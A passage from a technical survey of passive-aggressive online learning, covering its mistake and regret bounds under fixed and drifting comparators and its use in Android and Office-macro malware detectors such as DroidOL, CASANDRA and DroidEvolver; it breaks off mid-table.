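PA also comes with mathematical guarantees, all of which compare it with some other linear classifier u, called the comparator. The comparator can be the best possible choice in hindsight, made with the whole stream in view. Write ℓ(u) for its loss on a file and ℓ for the learner's loss on the same file. If the learner starts with all weights at zero, then for every u, and for all three variants,

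sum of τ(2ℓ − τ‖x‖² − 2ℓ(u)) ≤ ‖u‖²

where the sum runs over all the files in the stream. The proof of this lemma tracks the squared distance between w and u. It starts at ‖u‖² and cannot fall below zero, so the total decrease over the stream is at most ‖u‖². An update by τyx decreases it by

2τy(u − w)·x − τ²‖x‖²

The definition of the hinge loss implies that y(w·x) equals 1 − ℓ whenever an update occurs, and that y(u·x) is at least 1 − ℓ(u). Substituting both shows that the decrease is at least τ(2ℓ − τ‖x‖² − 2ℓ(u)), and summing the decreases gives the lemma.

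For plain PA, where τ = ℓ/‖x‖², each update reduces the squared distance between w and u by at least (ℓ² − 2ℓ × ℓ(u))/‖x‖². If u has no loss on the file, the update brings w closer to u, by more when the learner's loss is larger. If u's loss is more than half the learner's, the update may move w away from u.

The simplest guarantee covers streams that some u classifies with a margin of at least 1 throughout. If no feature vector is longer than R, the lemma gives

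sum of ℓ² ≤ ‖u‖²R²

Every mistake has a loss of at least 1, so this also limits the number of mistakes, however long the stream is. The length of u reflects how hard the problem is. A file with a margin of at least 1 lies at least 1/‖u‖ from the boundary between the classes, so u has to be longer when the classes are closer together.

When no classifier is perfect, the comparator's own losses enter the bounds. Let H be the sum of its losses and Q the sum of their squares. As an example, take 10,000 files with vectors of length 1 and a comparator of length 10 that gives every file a margin of exactly 1. Now suppose that 1% of the labels are wrong. The comparator has a loss of 2 on each of those 100 files, so H = 200 and Q = 400:

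| Variant | Quantity limited | Upper bound | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA, vectors of length 1 | Sum of squared losses | (‖u‖ + 2√Q)² | 2,500 |
| PA-I | Number of mistakes | max(R², 1/C) × (‖u‖² + 2CH) | 500, with C = 1 |
| PA-II | Sum of squared losses | (R² + 1/(2C)) × (‖u‖² + 2CQ) | 900, with C = 0.25 |

Plain PA has the weakest bound because it takes its longest steps on the files with the largest loss, some of which are mislabelled. Because PA-I caps the step, a file with comparator loss ℓ(u) can add at most 2Cℓ(u) to the total. The bounds for PA-I and PA-II also show the trade-off seen in the experiments, since a small C reduces the term that depends on noise but increases the one that depends on ‖u‖.

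The table uses the values of C that give the lowest bounds, but finding the best value for PA-II requires knowing the comparator's losses. With C = 0.001, the value from the noise experiments, the PA-I bound in this example exceeds 100,000 mistakes on 10,000 files, so it guarantees nothing. The bounds are therefore little help in choosing C, though they show why it matters.

The bounds also do not show that PA makes fewer mistakes than the perceptron. In the example, Gentile's bound for the perceptron is 400 mistakes, against 500 for PA-I. With C = 1/R², the PA-I bound is never more than twice Gentile's. PA-II, with its best C, has the same bound as one that Freund and Schapire proved for the perceptron, although the PA-II result is stronger because it limits squared losses rather than just mistakes. The evidence for updating on correct but low-margin verdicts comes from experiments. Kivinen,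 Smola and Williamson (2002), in *Large Margin Classification for Moving Targets*, obtained similar mistake bounds with and without such updates, but the updates often reduced mistakes in their tests on artificial data.

The proofs assume nothing about where the files come from, so the bounds hold even if an opponent who knows the algorithm and its current weights chooses every file and label. This is useful for malware detection, but the bounds don't account for the delay in labels. They apply to the loss just before each update, not to the loss of the older weights that classified the file when it arrived.

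### What a fixed comparator can hide

The bounds also say little when the comparator itself does badly. Consider a stream in which every file has the same single feature, x = 1, and the labels alternate between +1 and −1. PA starts with a weight of 0, has a loss of 1 on the first file and moves its weight to 1. The second file has the label −1, so the margin is −1, the loss is 2 and the weight moves to −1. The third file has the label +1, the loss is again 2, and the weight returns to 1. PA is wrong every time, if a score of zero counts as an error. Over T files its total squared loss is

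1 + 4(T − 1) = 4T − 3

PA gets every file in this stream wrong and still stays within its bound. The comparator with the smallest squared loss is u = 0, which has a loss of 1 on every file, so Q = T and the bound is (0 + 2√T)² = 4T mistakes. A classifier that called every file malicious would be right half the time. The guarantees for the softer variants also allow a mistake on every file, because on this stream the PA-I bound is at least 2T mistakes and the PA-II bound is more than T, whatever the value of C.

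Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best comparator. A low-regret guarantee usually means that the average regret shrinks towards zero as the stream gets longer. The PA bounds are weaker because they multiply the comparator's loss by a constant, which is about 4 for plain PA when Q is large. This factor matters little if some fixed classifier is nearly perfect, but a drifting stream may have no such classifier.

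A bound against a fixed comparator can also be far higher than the learner's actual loss. If the labels in the same one-feature stream change only after every 1,000 files, PA errs only on the first file of each block. Over 10,000 files, it makes 10 mistakes, and its total squared loss is 1 + 9 × 4 = 37. Any fixed classifier is wrong about at least 5,000 of those files, and the bound against the best fixed comparator is still 4T, or 40,000. Explaining PA's success here requires a comparison with a classifier that also changes.

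### Guarantees against a moving comparator

In *Tracking the Best Linear Predictor*, Herbster and Warmuth (2001) call bounds against one fixed predictor static, and bounds against a changing sequence of predictors shifting. A shifting bound needs a term that grows with the amount of change. Without this term, the sequence could switch to a new classifier for every file and never be wrong, and no learner could match it. The term is usually proportional to the total movement S, the sum of the distances between consecutive predictors in the sequence.

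The proof of the PA lemma shows what else a shifting bound needs. When the comparator moves from u to u′, the squared distance between the learner's weights w and the comparator changes by

‖u′‖² − ‖u‖² − 2w·(u′ − u)

The first two terms cancel over the stream, except at its ends. The last can be as large as 2‖w‖ times the distance moved, so the same movement can make this term larger when the learner's weights are large. To keep the learner's hypothesis from growing too large, Herbster and Warmuth projected it into a suitable convex region after every step, which turns static bounds into shifting ones.

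Kivinen and colleagues applied the idea to classification with a simplified form of Gentile's algorithm ALMA, which shrinks the weight vector back to length B whenever an update makes it longer. If a sequence of comparators, none longer than B, gives every file a margin of at least 1, the algorithm makes at most

R²(B² + 2BS)

mistakes. The cost of movement is linear, so twice as much drift adds twice as many mistakes to that part of the bound. The same calculation gives the same limit on PA's total squared loss, as long as its weights never exceed length B.

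In the stream with blocks of 1,000 files, a comparator that switches between +1 and −1 has no loss. It moves a distance of 2 at each of the nine changes, so S = 18. With B = 1 and R = 1, the bound is 1 + 2 × 18 = 37, which equals PA's loss. If the labels alternate with every file, S = 2(T − 1) and the bound is 4T − 3, again equal to PA's loss. The shifting bound is thus much lower for the first stream, which PA can follow, than for the alternating one, which it cannot, while the static bound is 4T for both.

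PA's weights stay between −1 and 1 in these examples, but the algorithm does not keep them small in general. On vectors of length 1, an update with loss ℓ changes the squared length of w by ℓ(2 − ℓ). An opponent who keeps sending files whose current score is zero therefore adds 1 to the squared length each time. With two or more features that can take any value, such files always exist, so the weights can grow without limit. PA-I and PA-II slow this growth but do not stop it.

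Large weights are a problem because a change in the data can make many of them wrong at once. Suppose PA has learned 1,000 features that never occur together, and all of them change meaning. PA then has to make 1,000 mistakes, one for each feature, before it has fully adapted, because an update on one file doesn't help with files that share no features with it.

Forgetting is another way to keep old weights from dominating. Cavallanti, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile (2007), in *Tracking the best hyperplane with a simple budget Perceptron*, analysed a shifting perceptron that shrinks its old weights before adding each new correction. After k mistakes, it multiplies them by

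1 − λ/(λ + k)

where λ controls how fast it forgets. With λ = 0 it is the ordinary perceptron. Its weights can still grow, but at a controlled rate. If λ is set to S/(4U), where U is the length of the longest comparator, the number of mistakes is at most

D + e√((8SU + U²)D) + e²(8SU + U²) + e(2S + 3U)

where D is the comparators' total hinge loss and e is about 2.718. This is also linear in S, but the constants are large. For the stream of ten blocks the bound is about 1,180 mistakes, compared with the 10 that plain PA makes.

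An algorithm can have a guarantee without forgetting. Cavallanti and colleagues point out that the unmodified perceptron also has a shifting bound, but a worse one, because the penalty for movement grows with the square of the movement. The bound holds because the squared length of the perceptron's weight vector grows by at most 1 per mistake when the input vectors have length 1, so the weights stay small if it makes few mistakes. This argument does not carry over directly to PA, which can also change its weights after correct verdicts.

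### Does forgetting help in practice?

Cavallanti and colleagues tested forgetting on the first 20,000 stories in a chronological Reuters news archive. The task was to recognise stories on a target topic, which changed up to seven times during the stream. The shifting perceptron did no better than the ordinary one when the topic changed at most once, but it did better when the topic changed more often. However, the researchers had tuned λ by hand for each number of changes, which would not be possible in advance for a deployed learner. Perceptrons that stored only a limited number of past examples also tended to do better than unlimited ones when the topic changed often.

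The experiment also shows how much old weights can hinder learning. A perceptron starting from nothing made about 260 mistakes on a block of 2,500 stories, or roughly 2,080 over eight such blocks. Carrying the old weights from block to block made the same eight blocks considerably harder to learn. The second-order perceptron, which like AROW keeps information about how features vary together, deteriorated faster than the ordinary perceptron as changes became more frequent. This indirectly supports the worry that accumulated certainty slows adaptation.

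In the simulations in *Regret Minimization With Concept Drift*, however, Crammer, Even-Dar and colleagues found no benefit from forgetting. They let the true classifier drift a little with each of 5,000 examples, either at random or steadily in one direction, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. When they tuned the shifting perceptron and a perceptron with limited storage, the best settings turned both into the ordinary perceptron. With some forgetting, the shifting perceptron made 2% more mistakes than the ordinary one in a typical random-drift experiment and 4% more in one with steady drift.

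A modified perceptron, which keeps its weight vector at a constant length without forgetting, made about 4% and 15% fewer mistakes than the ordinary perceptron in those two experiments. It did worse when the data varied in many independent directions, and Crammer, Even-Dar and colleagues could not explain why.

The two sets of results probably differ because they involve different kinds of drift. When one news topic suddenly replaces another, most old weights become useless and the learner does better to discard them. Recent weights are still nearly right if the true classifier changes slowly. Android malware shows both patterns, with new families that arrive quickly and old ones that change over years, so a single rate of forgetting is unlikely to suit the whole stream.

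### How much movement a learner can tolerate

Shifting bounds also hold against an opponent, but the opponent can make them useless. In a strategy described by Crammer, Even-Dar and colleagues, the opponent moves the true classifier slightly in a random direction at each step and picks an input so close to the boundary that its label depends on that direction. No learner can do better than guessing, so the average error is one half, even though the true classifier moves slowly and is always right.

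This does not contradict the bounds of Cavallanti and colleagues, because those bounds depend on the comparator's hinge loss. A file very close to the comparator's boundary has a margin near zero, so even a perfect comparator has a loss of nearly 1 on it. Each such file raises the bound by about one mistake, so the learner can misclassify all of them and stay within the bound. Malware authors may well produce such files. If an author alters a program only until the detector passes it, the program ends up near the detector's boundary, which is close to the best boundary if the detector is good.

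To guarantee a useful limit on actual mistakes, Crammer, Even-Dar and colleagues restrict the opponent. Two classifiers are neighbours if the true classifier could move between them in one step, and at any time at most a small share q of the inputs may fall where two neighbours disagree. The inputs may otherwise change completely from one moment to the next. If some slowly moving sequence drawn from N possible classifiers is always right, and sudden jumps are rare, a learner can achieve an average error of the order of √(q ln N), though the general method is often too slow to use. The error does not shrink towards zero as the learner sees more files, because the true classifier can always move again. Crammer and colleagues also prove that even for the simplest classifiers, which apply a threshold to a single number, no learner can do better than the order of √q, so q would have to fall to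 a quarter of its value to halve the unavoidable error.

The best rate of forgetting normally depends on how much the comparator will move, which nobody knows beforehand. For regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a class, Jacobsen and Cutkosky (2024) removed this obstacle in *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting*. Their algorithm gives old data less weight and learns how quickly to reduce that weight as it runs. For T examples with d features, its regret against a moving comparator is of the order of d log T or √(dPT), whichever is larger, where P measures how much the comparator varies. They also proved that no algorithm can achieve a better order. If the comparator keeps changing at a steady pace, P and the regret both grow in proportion to T. The learner then has a constant extra loss per example, however long it runs.

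All these bounds compare the learner and the comparator on the same files. This is fair if the same files would have arrived no matter which classifier was in use. But a malware author who tests programs against the deployed detector would have sent different files to a different detector, so judging a learner in that case requires another measure, policy regret.

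## Passive-aggressive learning in malware detectors

PA's guarantees cover every possible stream, so only experiments can show how well it does on the streams that detectors face. In an early large experiment, *Identifying Suspicious URLs* (Ma, Saul and colleagues, 2009) collected about 20,000 web addresses a day for 100 days, roughly a third of them malicious. The malicious addresses came from emails that users of a large webmail service had reported as spam, and the benign ones from Yahoo's web directory. The features were the words in each address and facts about its host, such as who had registered the domain. Every new word or registrant added a feature, so the number of features grew from about 150,000 on the first day to 2.9 million on the last.

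Ma and colleagues compared online learners with a support vector machine (SVM), a batch method that fits a linear classifier to a stored set of examples:

| Learner | Training data | Errors over the 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, never retrained | First day | 3.5% |
| SVM, retrained daily | Previous day | Just under 3% |
| SVM, retrained daily | Previous 14–17 days | 1.8% |
| Perceptron | Each address once, in order | 2–3% |
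| PA | Each address once, in order | About 1.6% |
| Confidence-weighted | Each address once, in order | About 1% |

The SVM trained on 14 to 17 days of data used as much data as the computer's 4 GB of memory could hold. PA and logistic regression trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) did about as well without storing any examples. SGD takes a small step after each example in the direction that reduces the loss, so PA's exact correction had no visible advantage over small steps of a well-chosen size. The confidence-weighted learner did best, mainly because it missed fewer malicious addresses. Ma and colleagues suggest that it could change the weights of new features quickly without disturbing established ones.

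The malicious addresses came from spam and the benign ones from directories, so a classifier could do well by telling the two sources apart. The measured error rates may therefore be lower than they would be in ordinary browsing, but the comparison between learners is fair because they all benefited from this difference.

### How DroidOL works

DroidOL, an Android detector, follows the same plan with features taken from program structure. Narayanan, Liu and colleagues (2016) describe three steps in *Adaptive and Scalable Android Malware Detection through Online Learning*.

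The first step turns each app into a control-flow graph that spans all its functions. Each node is an instruction, and nodes that call a security-sensitive API function are labeled with that function's name.

The second step uses the Weisfeiler-Lehman method to turn the graph into numbers. In each round, the method extends every node's label with the sorted labels of the nodes it leads to. For example, in an app that reads the phone's latitude and then writes data to a network connection, the first node starts with the label "getLatitude". After one round, its label is "getLatitude + writeBytes", which describes a possible leak of the user's location. Further rounds cover larger neighbourhoods. Each distinct label is a feature whose value is the number of times it occurs in the app.

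In the third step, a linear classifier scores the app and then learns from the true label with the plain, uncapped PA update. Because the features are counts, the update changes the weights of frequent labels most. Suppose one label occurs 30 times in an app and 100 others occur once each. Then ‖x‖² is 30² + 100 = 1,000, and the frequent label accounts for 90% of the change in the app's score. On raw counts, most of the correction therefore comes from whatever the app does most often, which need not be what makes it malicious.

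### Online updates against daily retraining

Narayanan and colleagues tested DroidOL on 87,257 apps from seven markets, dated from 1 January to 13 August 2014 and sorted into 224 daily batches. They compared it with Drebin, with a linear SVM on DroidOL's own features, and with CSBD, which takes a vote among many decision trees trained on control-flow signatures. Each competitor followed four schedules:

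- Once: train on the first day's apps and never retrain.
- Daily: retrain every day on the previous day's apps.
- MultiOnce: train once on ten days of apps.
- MultiDaily: retrain every day on the previous ten days, the most that a machine with 32 GB of memory could handle.

DroidOL classified 84.29% of the apps correctly. It beat Drebin and CSBD by more than 20 percentage points when they were never retrained. Under the MultiDaily schedule, its lead was just over 3 points against CSBD, 4 against the SVM and 5 against Drebin. Most of the benefit therefore came from using recent data, which daily retraining also does.

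The mix of markets may have made the task easier. About 40% of the apps from Google Play were malicious, compared with 81% of those from the Chinese market Anzhi. A rule that gave every app the more common label in its market would have been right 64% of the time, about as often as the detectors that were never retrained. If apps from Chinese markets share certain libraries, a classifier could learn to recognise the market instead of the malware.

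DroidOL's feature list grew from 13,655 on the first day to 1,653,496 on the last. When Narayanan and colleagues restricted it to the first day's features, its error rate was 3.3 percentage points higher, enough to cancel most or all of its lead over CSBD. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that using a fixed feature list reduces performance very little, but their list held the 20,000 most useful features from three months of apps, whereas DroidOL's held the features that had appeared on a single day. The higher error rate may therefore reflect a poor initial list more than a lasting need for new features.

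### Fast updates and long memory

Narayanan and colleagues attribute DroidOL's lead to updating quickly while retaining what it learned from older apps. Nobody had grouped the 2014 apps into families, so the researchers studied malicious apps from the older Drebin collection, dating from 2009 to 2012. For nearly 80% of these apps, another member of the same family was created on the same day, which suggests that a detector should update at least daily. For more than 40%, some member of the same family was created over a year earlier or later, so a detector that retains only what it learned in the last few days might lack examples of the family.

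Both inferences are weak. A relative created on the same day helps only if it arrives first and the detector has its label in time. The existence of a distant relative does not prove that the detector needs a long memory. If a family releases new samples every week for two years, every sample has a relative at least a year away, but a ten-day window always contains recent relatives too. The 2014 stream also lasted only 224 days, so a memory of more than a year cannot explain DroidOL's results on it.

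The experiment gives some support to both parts of the explanation, since daily retraining beat no retraining and training on ten days of data beat training on one day. But no batch learner had access to the whole history. DroidOL updated more often and learned from more apps than its competitors, so the results do not separate the two effects.

Narayanan and colleagues also describe online learning as having an effectively infinite batch size. This overstates what PA retains, because it keeps only its weights, and later updates can overwrite what it learned from earlier apps. Kamol and colleagues' continual-learning experiments illustrate the risk with a different type of model. Training on each year in turn without any old data gave much lower F1 scores than training on all years together, and replaying a stored sample of old apps recovered only part of the difference.

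### Instant labels and too much malware

DroidOL received each app's correct label immediately after classifying it, which meant about 390 labels a day. *DRMD* cites an estimate that an average company can review only 80 samples a day by hand. The labels would therefore have to come from antivirus votes, and usable labels can take from ten days to more than two years to arrive, according to *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020).

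The timing of training labels can have a large effect on measured performance. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) compared training labels available before the test files appeared with labels collected later, after the antivirus votes had matured. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the later labels raised the measured detection rate from 72% to 91%.

DroidOL's competitors had the same mature labels, so the delay does not by itself invalidate the comparison. But the delay removes the main advantage of updating after every app, because if labels arrive a month late, an online learner and a batch learner retrained daily both work from information at least a month old. DroidOL might still benefit from having learned from more apps.

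DroidOL's precision also depends on the proportion of malware, which was 49% in this stream. Suppose DroidOL made errors equally often on malicious and benign apps. If only 10% of apps were malicious, the same error rates would give a precision of 37%, so nearly two out of three alarms would be false. Newer benchmarks use a lower proportion of malware and avoid mixing app markets. *More Is Never Less* (2026), for example, uses 224,965 apps from Google Play alone, dated by upload time, with nine benign apps for every malicious one.

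### Confidence-weighted learning on the same apps

A year after DroidOL, its first author and other colleagues replaced PA with confidence-weighted learning in a new detector, CASANDRA. *Context-aware, Adaptive and Scalable Android Malware Detection through Online Learning (extended version)* (Narayanan, Chandramohan and colleagues, 2017) reports that CASANDRA reached 89.92% accuracy on the same collection, 5.6 points more than DroidOL.

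CASANDRA's features also differ from DroidOL's. The trojan Geinimi and the Yahoo Weather app both read the user's location and send it to a server, so the kind of label DroidOL uses looks the same for both. CASANDRA adds information about whether a user's action or a background event triggers the code, which distinguishes the two apps.

The SVM results indicate that the new learner contributed more than the new features. Under the MultiDaily schedule, the SVM classified about 80% of the apps correctly with DroidOL's features and slightly under 81% with CASANDRA's. If better features had produced most of the 5.6-point gain, the SVM should have improved more. Narayanan and colleagues also tried PA while building CASANDRA and found confidence-weighted learning more accurate. They believe PA changes the weights of well-established features too readily and so fits noise, such as a wrong label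 on an app that secretly sends text messages.

Confidence-weighted learning beat PA on both the web addresses and the apps. These results show no sign that accumulated certainty slowed its adaptation, but both streams lasted less than eight months, and the effect may matter more over longer periods. When CASANDRA learned from 44 months of older apps, the weight of a feature typical of the ADRD family rose quickly as the family spread. ADRD had almost disappeared by March 2011, but the weight was still large and positive in September 2012. A linear online learner changes a feature's weight only when an app contains that feature, so PA would also keep the weights it had learned for a family that had disappeared.

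The same experiments weaken the case for using online learning to save computing time. A CASANDRA update took 0.013 seconds on average, compared with 0.6 seconds for retraining Drebin on ten days of apps and 14.5 seconds for CSBD. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that periodic retraining is impractical, but 15 seconds is a short time for a detector that retrains once a day. Memory was the tighter limit on their machine.

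### Correcting false alarms after deployment

PA can also repair a detector already trained with a batch method. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (Raff, Filar and Holt, 2020) studies 58 legitimate Microsoft Office documents that a commercial detector kept flagging for malicious macros, which are small programs inside documents. Most of the files came from two widely used financial tools. The usual remedy is a list of approved files, each identified by a fingerprint of its exact contents, but this fails for Office documents because every edit changes the fingerprint. The vendor's next model can take months to arrive, and some customers switch off a detector that raises too many false alarms.

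Raff and colleagues trained a neural network, MalConv, on the raw text of the macros, then used its last internal layer as the feature vector for a linear classifier. When a customer reports a false alarm, a plain PA update corrects the classifier on that file. PA-I would be unsuitable here because its limit on the size of each update might leave the file flagged.

In the experiment, the 58 files arrived one by one, and the classifier updated after each false alarm. Raff and colleagues repeated this in 200 random orders. They compared PA with SGD on the same network and with the boosted decision trees of the original detector, which cannot learn from single files. In the table, recall refers to a separate large test set, with a false positive rate of about 0.1% and no updates:

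| Model | Recall | Hard files flagged without updates | Hard files flagged with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv with PA | 58.4% | 58.6% | 4.3% |
| MalConv with SGD | 66.2% | 37.9% | 26.5% |
| Boosted trees | 99.7% | 100% | Not possible |

PA needed 2.5 corrections on average and never more than five, whereas SGD made between 13 and 18 errors. This is the clearest practical advantage of PA's exact correction, which had made no difference on the web addresses. However, the test is narrow because most of the files came from two products, so a correction for one file probably fixed many similar ones. The sequence of files hardly mattered across the 200 orders, but this does not show how PA would do on another customer's files.

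Every correction moved the classifier towards calling files benign. With the original alarm threshold, recall on the large test set fell from 58.35% to 28.17%, while the false positive rate fell from 0.1% to about 0.001%. The classifier could still rank files well, but its scores had shifted downwards. To recalibrate it, the customer sends the new weights, a few kilobytes, to the vendor without having to share any documents. The vendor then lowers the threshold until the false positive rate on the vendor's own files is 0.1% again. This restored recall to 58% and left all 58 hard files classified as benign.

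### Checking an update before accepting it

An uncapped update on a wrong label could ruin the classifier, so Raff and colleagues added a check. Before deployment, the vendor groups its training files into 1,024 clusters and gives customers the centre of each cluster, the number of files in it and the share that are malicious. The program estimates the share of training files that a set of weights would classify correctly by classifying each centre and assuming that all files in the cluster would get the same verdict.

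Suppose there are only two clusters, one with 600 files, 5% of them malicious, and one with 400 files, 90% of them malicious. A classifier that labels the first benign and the second malicious gets 570 + 360 = 930 of the 1,000 files right. If an update makes it label both benign, it gets 570 + 40 = 610 right, and the estimate drops from 0.93 to 0.61. The program could block any update that lowers the estimate by more than, say, 0.05. It always compares the new weights with the original ones, so a series of small changes cannot do serious damage unnoticed.

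To test the check, Raff and colleagues updated the classifier on training files with the wrong label. They compared the estimated damage with the actual change in AUC, the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one. The two agreed closely, even when an update reduced the classifier almost to guessing.

The check is less sensitive to other kinds of damage. It missed the loss of half the recall at the old threshold because the estimate barely changed during the 58-file experiment. It can also miss damage confined to a small group of files. A cluster with 1% of the training files can change the estimate by at most 0.01, so an update that let through an entire malware family might pass the check.

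Even after recalibration, the patched classifier missed about 42% of malicious documents, while the boosted trees missed fewer than 1%. Raff and colleagues therefore recommend switching from the trees to the patched classifier only when a customer reports one of these persistent false alarms, and switching back once a new version of the trees handles that customer's files. Until then, the customer has fewer interruptions but much less protection. Suppressing the trees' alarms only on documents very similar to a corrected one might reduce recall less, but they did not test a narrower remedy of this kind. They also did not consider attacks on the model, arguing that malware authors can still get what they want by simpler means.

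### Other online learners

A PA update uses only the newest file and the current weights. Follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) methods instead choose the weights that would have done best on all files so far, with penalties that keep the weights small and stable. For speed, they replace each past loss with a linear approximation. *Predicting Risk Level of Executables* (Huynh, Ng and Ariyapala, 2017) introduces FTRL-DP, a version for drifting data in which the influence of earlier weight vectors decays exponentially with age.

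FTRL-DP predicts what share of 52 antivirus engines will flag a Windows program, rather than whether the program is malicious. Huynh and colleagues therefore did not have to discard files on which the engines disagree. They ran about 100,000 programs in a sandbox for a minute each and extracted 482 features, such as how often a program called each system function. FTRL-DP's predictions were off by 0.116 on average, compared with 0.123 for an established FTRL method and 0.156 for logistic regression retrained every month on the previous six months.

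The improvement over batch learning is substantial, but the benefit of fading is less certain. Huynh and colleagues reported FTRL-DP's results at the best-performing fading rate, which could account for some of its small lead over the older method. They did not test PA, and, as with DroidOL, no batch learner had the full history. The programs' stored dates ran from 2010 to 2014, but the collection dated from 2016, so the antivirus votes had probably had years to settle.

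More recent work uses decision trees. In *Towards Online Malware Detection using Process Resource Utilization Metrics*, Diamantopoulos, Natsos and Symeonidis (2026) try to detect infected computers from their processor, memory, disk and network use. Their data consist of 28,213 snapshots, taken every ten seconds while 104 malware samples ran, and about 45% show an infected machine. The online learner is an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that keep growing and changing as examples arrive.

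On a random split of the data, an ordinary random forest beat the online one. With the data in time order and the first year used for initial training, the online forest did better, with about 78% accuracy. But the ordinary forest never retrained, so this result shows the value of new data, not of online learning in particular. In another test, the online forest received labels for only some of the malicious snapshots. Its accuracy was about 65% when half of them were labeled and 75% when 90% were, and it still beat the ordinary forest when fewer than a quarter were labeled.

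Snapshots from the same run are also very similar. If the stream keeps them in order, the learner has usually received the correct label for the same machine ten seconds earlier. A rule that repeated the last label would then be wrong only when an infection starts or ends, a few hundred times in 28,213 snapshots. An accuracy of 78% would be poor by comparison, and it would be weak evidence of how well the forest recognises new malware.

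### Is PA still competitive?

PA is probably not competitive as the main classifier in a malware detector. Confidence-weighted learning beat it on both streams where researchers compared them, and modern batch methods can beat it by much more. Raff and colleagues also trained PA directly on the 328 features that analysts had designed for the macro detector. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 2.3% of the malicious documents, while boosted trees with the same features caught 99.7%. That test used a random split, so it does not show how either method would cope with drift, but online updates would have to close a very large gap for PA to compete.

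The result may be less of a problem for PA in Android malware detection. Macro detection with a few hundred features seems to require combinations of features, which a linear classifier cannot represent. Linear classifiers do much better with many thousands of strings, as in Drebin, and Kan and colleagues found that Drebin's linear classifier performed about as well as a neural network over four years of drift. PA is most likely to work well on data of this kind.

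Current studies rarely include passive-aggressive (PA) learning. *ADAPT* (2025) builds on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, and compares its method with two online ones: an adaptive random forest and DroidEvolver++, which trains on its own predictions. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) retrains four batch models, including an SVM and boosted trees, when it detects drift. A fair test of PA against such methods would use several years of apps in time order, with about 10% malware and labels that arrive late. None of the PA experiments described here meets all these conditions.

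PA remains useful when a detector must learn immediately from one or two files, as with the macro documents, and someone can confirm the labels. Updating a whole detector this way requires far more labels than analysts can provide.

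## Updating on the classifier's own labels

Detectors often run without fresh labels while they wait for analysts or for antivirus votes to settle. Some researchers fill the gap with pseudo-labels, which the model produces itself and then trains on as if they were true. *Advanced Malware Detection for Android Platform* (Xu, 2018) gives the practical reasons for this. The recall of a detector at the Chinese company Baidu fell by 7.6% within six months of its training in January 2016, and retraining it required newly labelled apps. When such labels are scarce, developers retrain less often, and new malware has longer to spread undetected.

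A classifier that trains on its own labels can transfer what it learned about old features to new ones. Suppose a PA classifier gives a weight of 0.5 to a string typical of older malware. An app arrives with that string and another that the classifier has never seen. The score is 0.5, so the classifier labels the app malicious. If it trains on this label, PA raises both weights by 0.25. A later app that contains only the new string scores 0.25, so the classifier labels it malicious too, without an analyst's help.

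A passive-aggressive update on the classifier's own label cannot correct a mistake. The margin measured against that label is never negative, so the update can only push the score further toward the label the classifier already chose. Correcting a mistake requires a label from another source.

### How DroidEvolver updates itself

*DroidEvolver* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) gets second opinions from a pool of five linear online learners, one of which is PA. All five start from the same labelled apps, with Android API calls as features. Xu explains the reason for the pool in a thesis on an earlier version: models that learn by different rules are unlikely to become outdated at the same time.

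For each new app, DroidEvolver first looks for models that are "ageing", meaning that they no longer represent apps of this kind well. It keeps a buffer of earlier apps and calculates an indicator for each model:

indicator = (buffered apps with the same verdict that lie closer to the boundary) / (buffered apps with the same verdict)

Suppose the buffer holds 200 apps that a model calls malicious, and the new app scores higher than 40 of them. The indicator is 40/200, or 0.2, which is outside Xu's acceptable range of 0.3 to 0.7, so the model counts as ageing for this app.

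DroidEvolver then takes a weighted vote of the remaining models and uses the result as both its verdict and the pseudo-label. Each ageing model adds the app's new API calls to its feature list and updates its weights on the pseudo-label using its own learning rule. If all the models are ageing, they all vote and none of them learns from the result.

The indicator is a weak test for drift. If new apps were just like the old ones, their indicators would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 60% would still fall outside the range. Xu chose the range's thresholds because they gave the highest accuracy on apps from 2011, and found that accuracy was high when the indicator flagged many apps. The indicator may therefore mainly keep the models learning from each other.

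How much DroidEvolver's models can learn from each other depends on whether they make different mistakes. If five models are each wrong on 20% of apps, a simple majority vote is wrong on about 6% when their errors are independent, but on 20% when they are all wrong on the same apps. DroidEvolver's models probably share many of their errors, because they are all linear and start from the same apps and features.

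### Five years without new labels

Xu and colleagues trained DroidEvolver on 6,286 apps from 2011 and tested it on 57,539 apps from the next five years. Its F1 score started at 95.27% and declined by an average of 1.06 points a year, which would leave it at about 90% in 2016. On average, it was more than twice MaMaDroid's. In the thesis version, accuracy fell somewhat faster, from 95.28% to 86.87%.

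The full dataset had 33,294 benign and 34,722 malicious apps, split almost evenly in every year after 2011. The test therefore lacked the realistic share of malware that *TESSERACT* requires, although it did follow the required time order. The dataset also left out most doubtful cases, because an app counted as benign only if no antivirus engine flagged it, and as malicious only if at least 15 of 63 did.

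For a detector that labels its own training data, this share affects more than the final score. Suppose a pool catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of benign apps. Out of 1,000 apps, it would produce these pseudo-labels:

| Share of malware | Labelled malicious | Of these, wrong | Labelled benign | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 5% | 525 | 10% |
| 10% | 135 | 33% | 865 | 1% |

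The pool is equally good in both rows, but when 10% of apps are malware, a third of the apps it labels malicious are benign. Its benign labels look much cleaner, though they still include every malicious app it missed.

Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues retested DroidEvolver in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection* (2021) after removing biases of this kind. According to *ADAPT*, DroidEvolver's performance then dropped suddenly and severely. The cause was self-poisoning, in which a model trains on its own errors and so makes more of them. Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues built a more robust version, DroidEvolver++, to reduce the problem. When it relied on pseudo-labels alone, it too deteriorated rapidly after a short period.

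### How one wrong label leads to the next

For example, a PA model in a pool of five models with equal votes might give a weight of 0.6 to a function that sends text messages, −0.2 to an advertising library and 0 to an encryption function absent from its training data. A malicious app with all three features then scores 0.4. The positive score correctly classifies the app as malicious, but it is unusually low, so DroidEvolver treats the model as ageing and excludes it from the vote. The other four models vote three to one for benign.

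The PA model now has to learn that the app is benign. Its loss is 1.4 and the app has three features, so each weight falls by 0.47:

| | Sends texts | Advertising library | Encryption | Score, first app | Score, second app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
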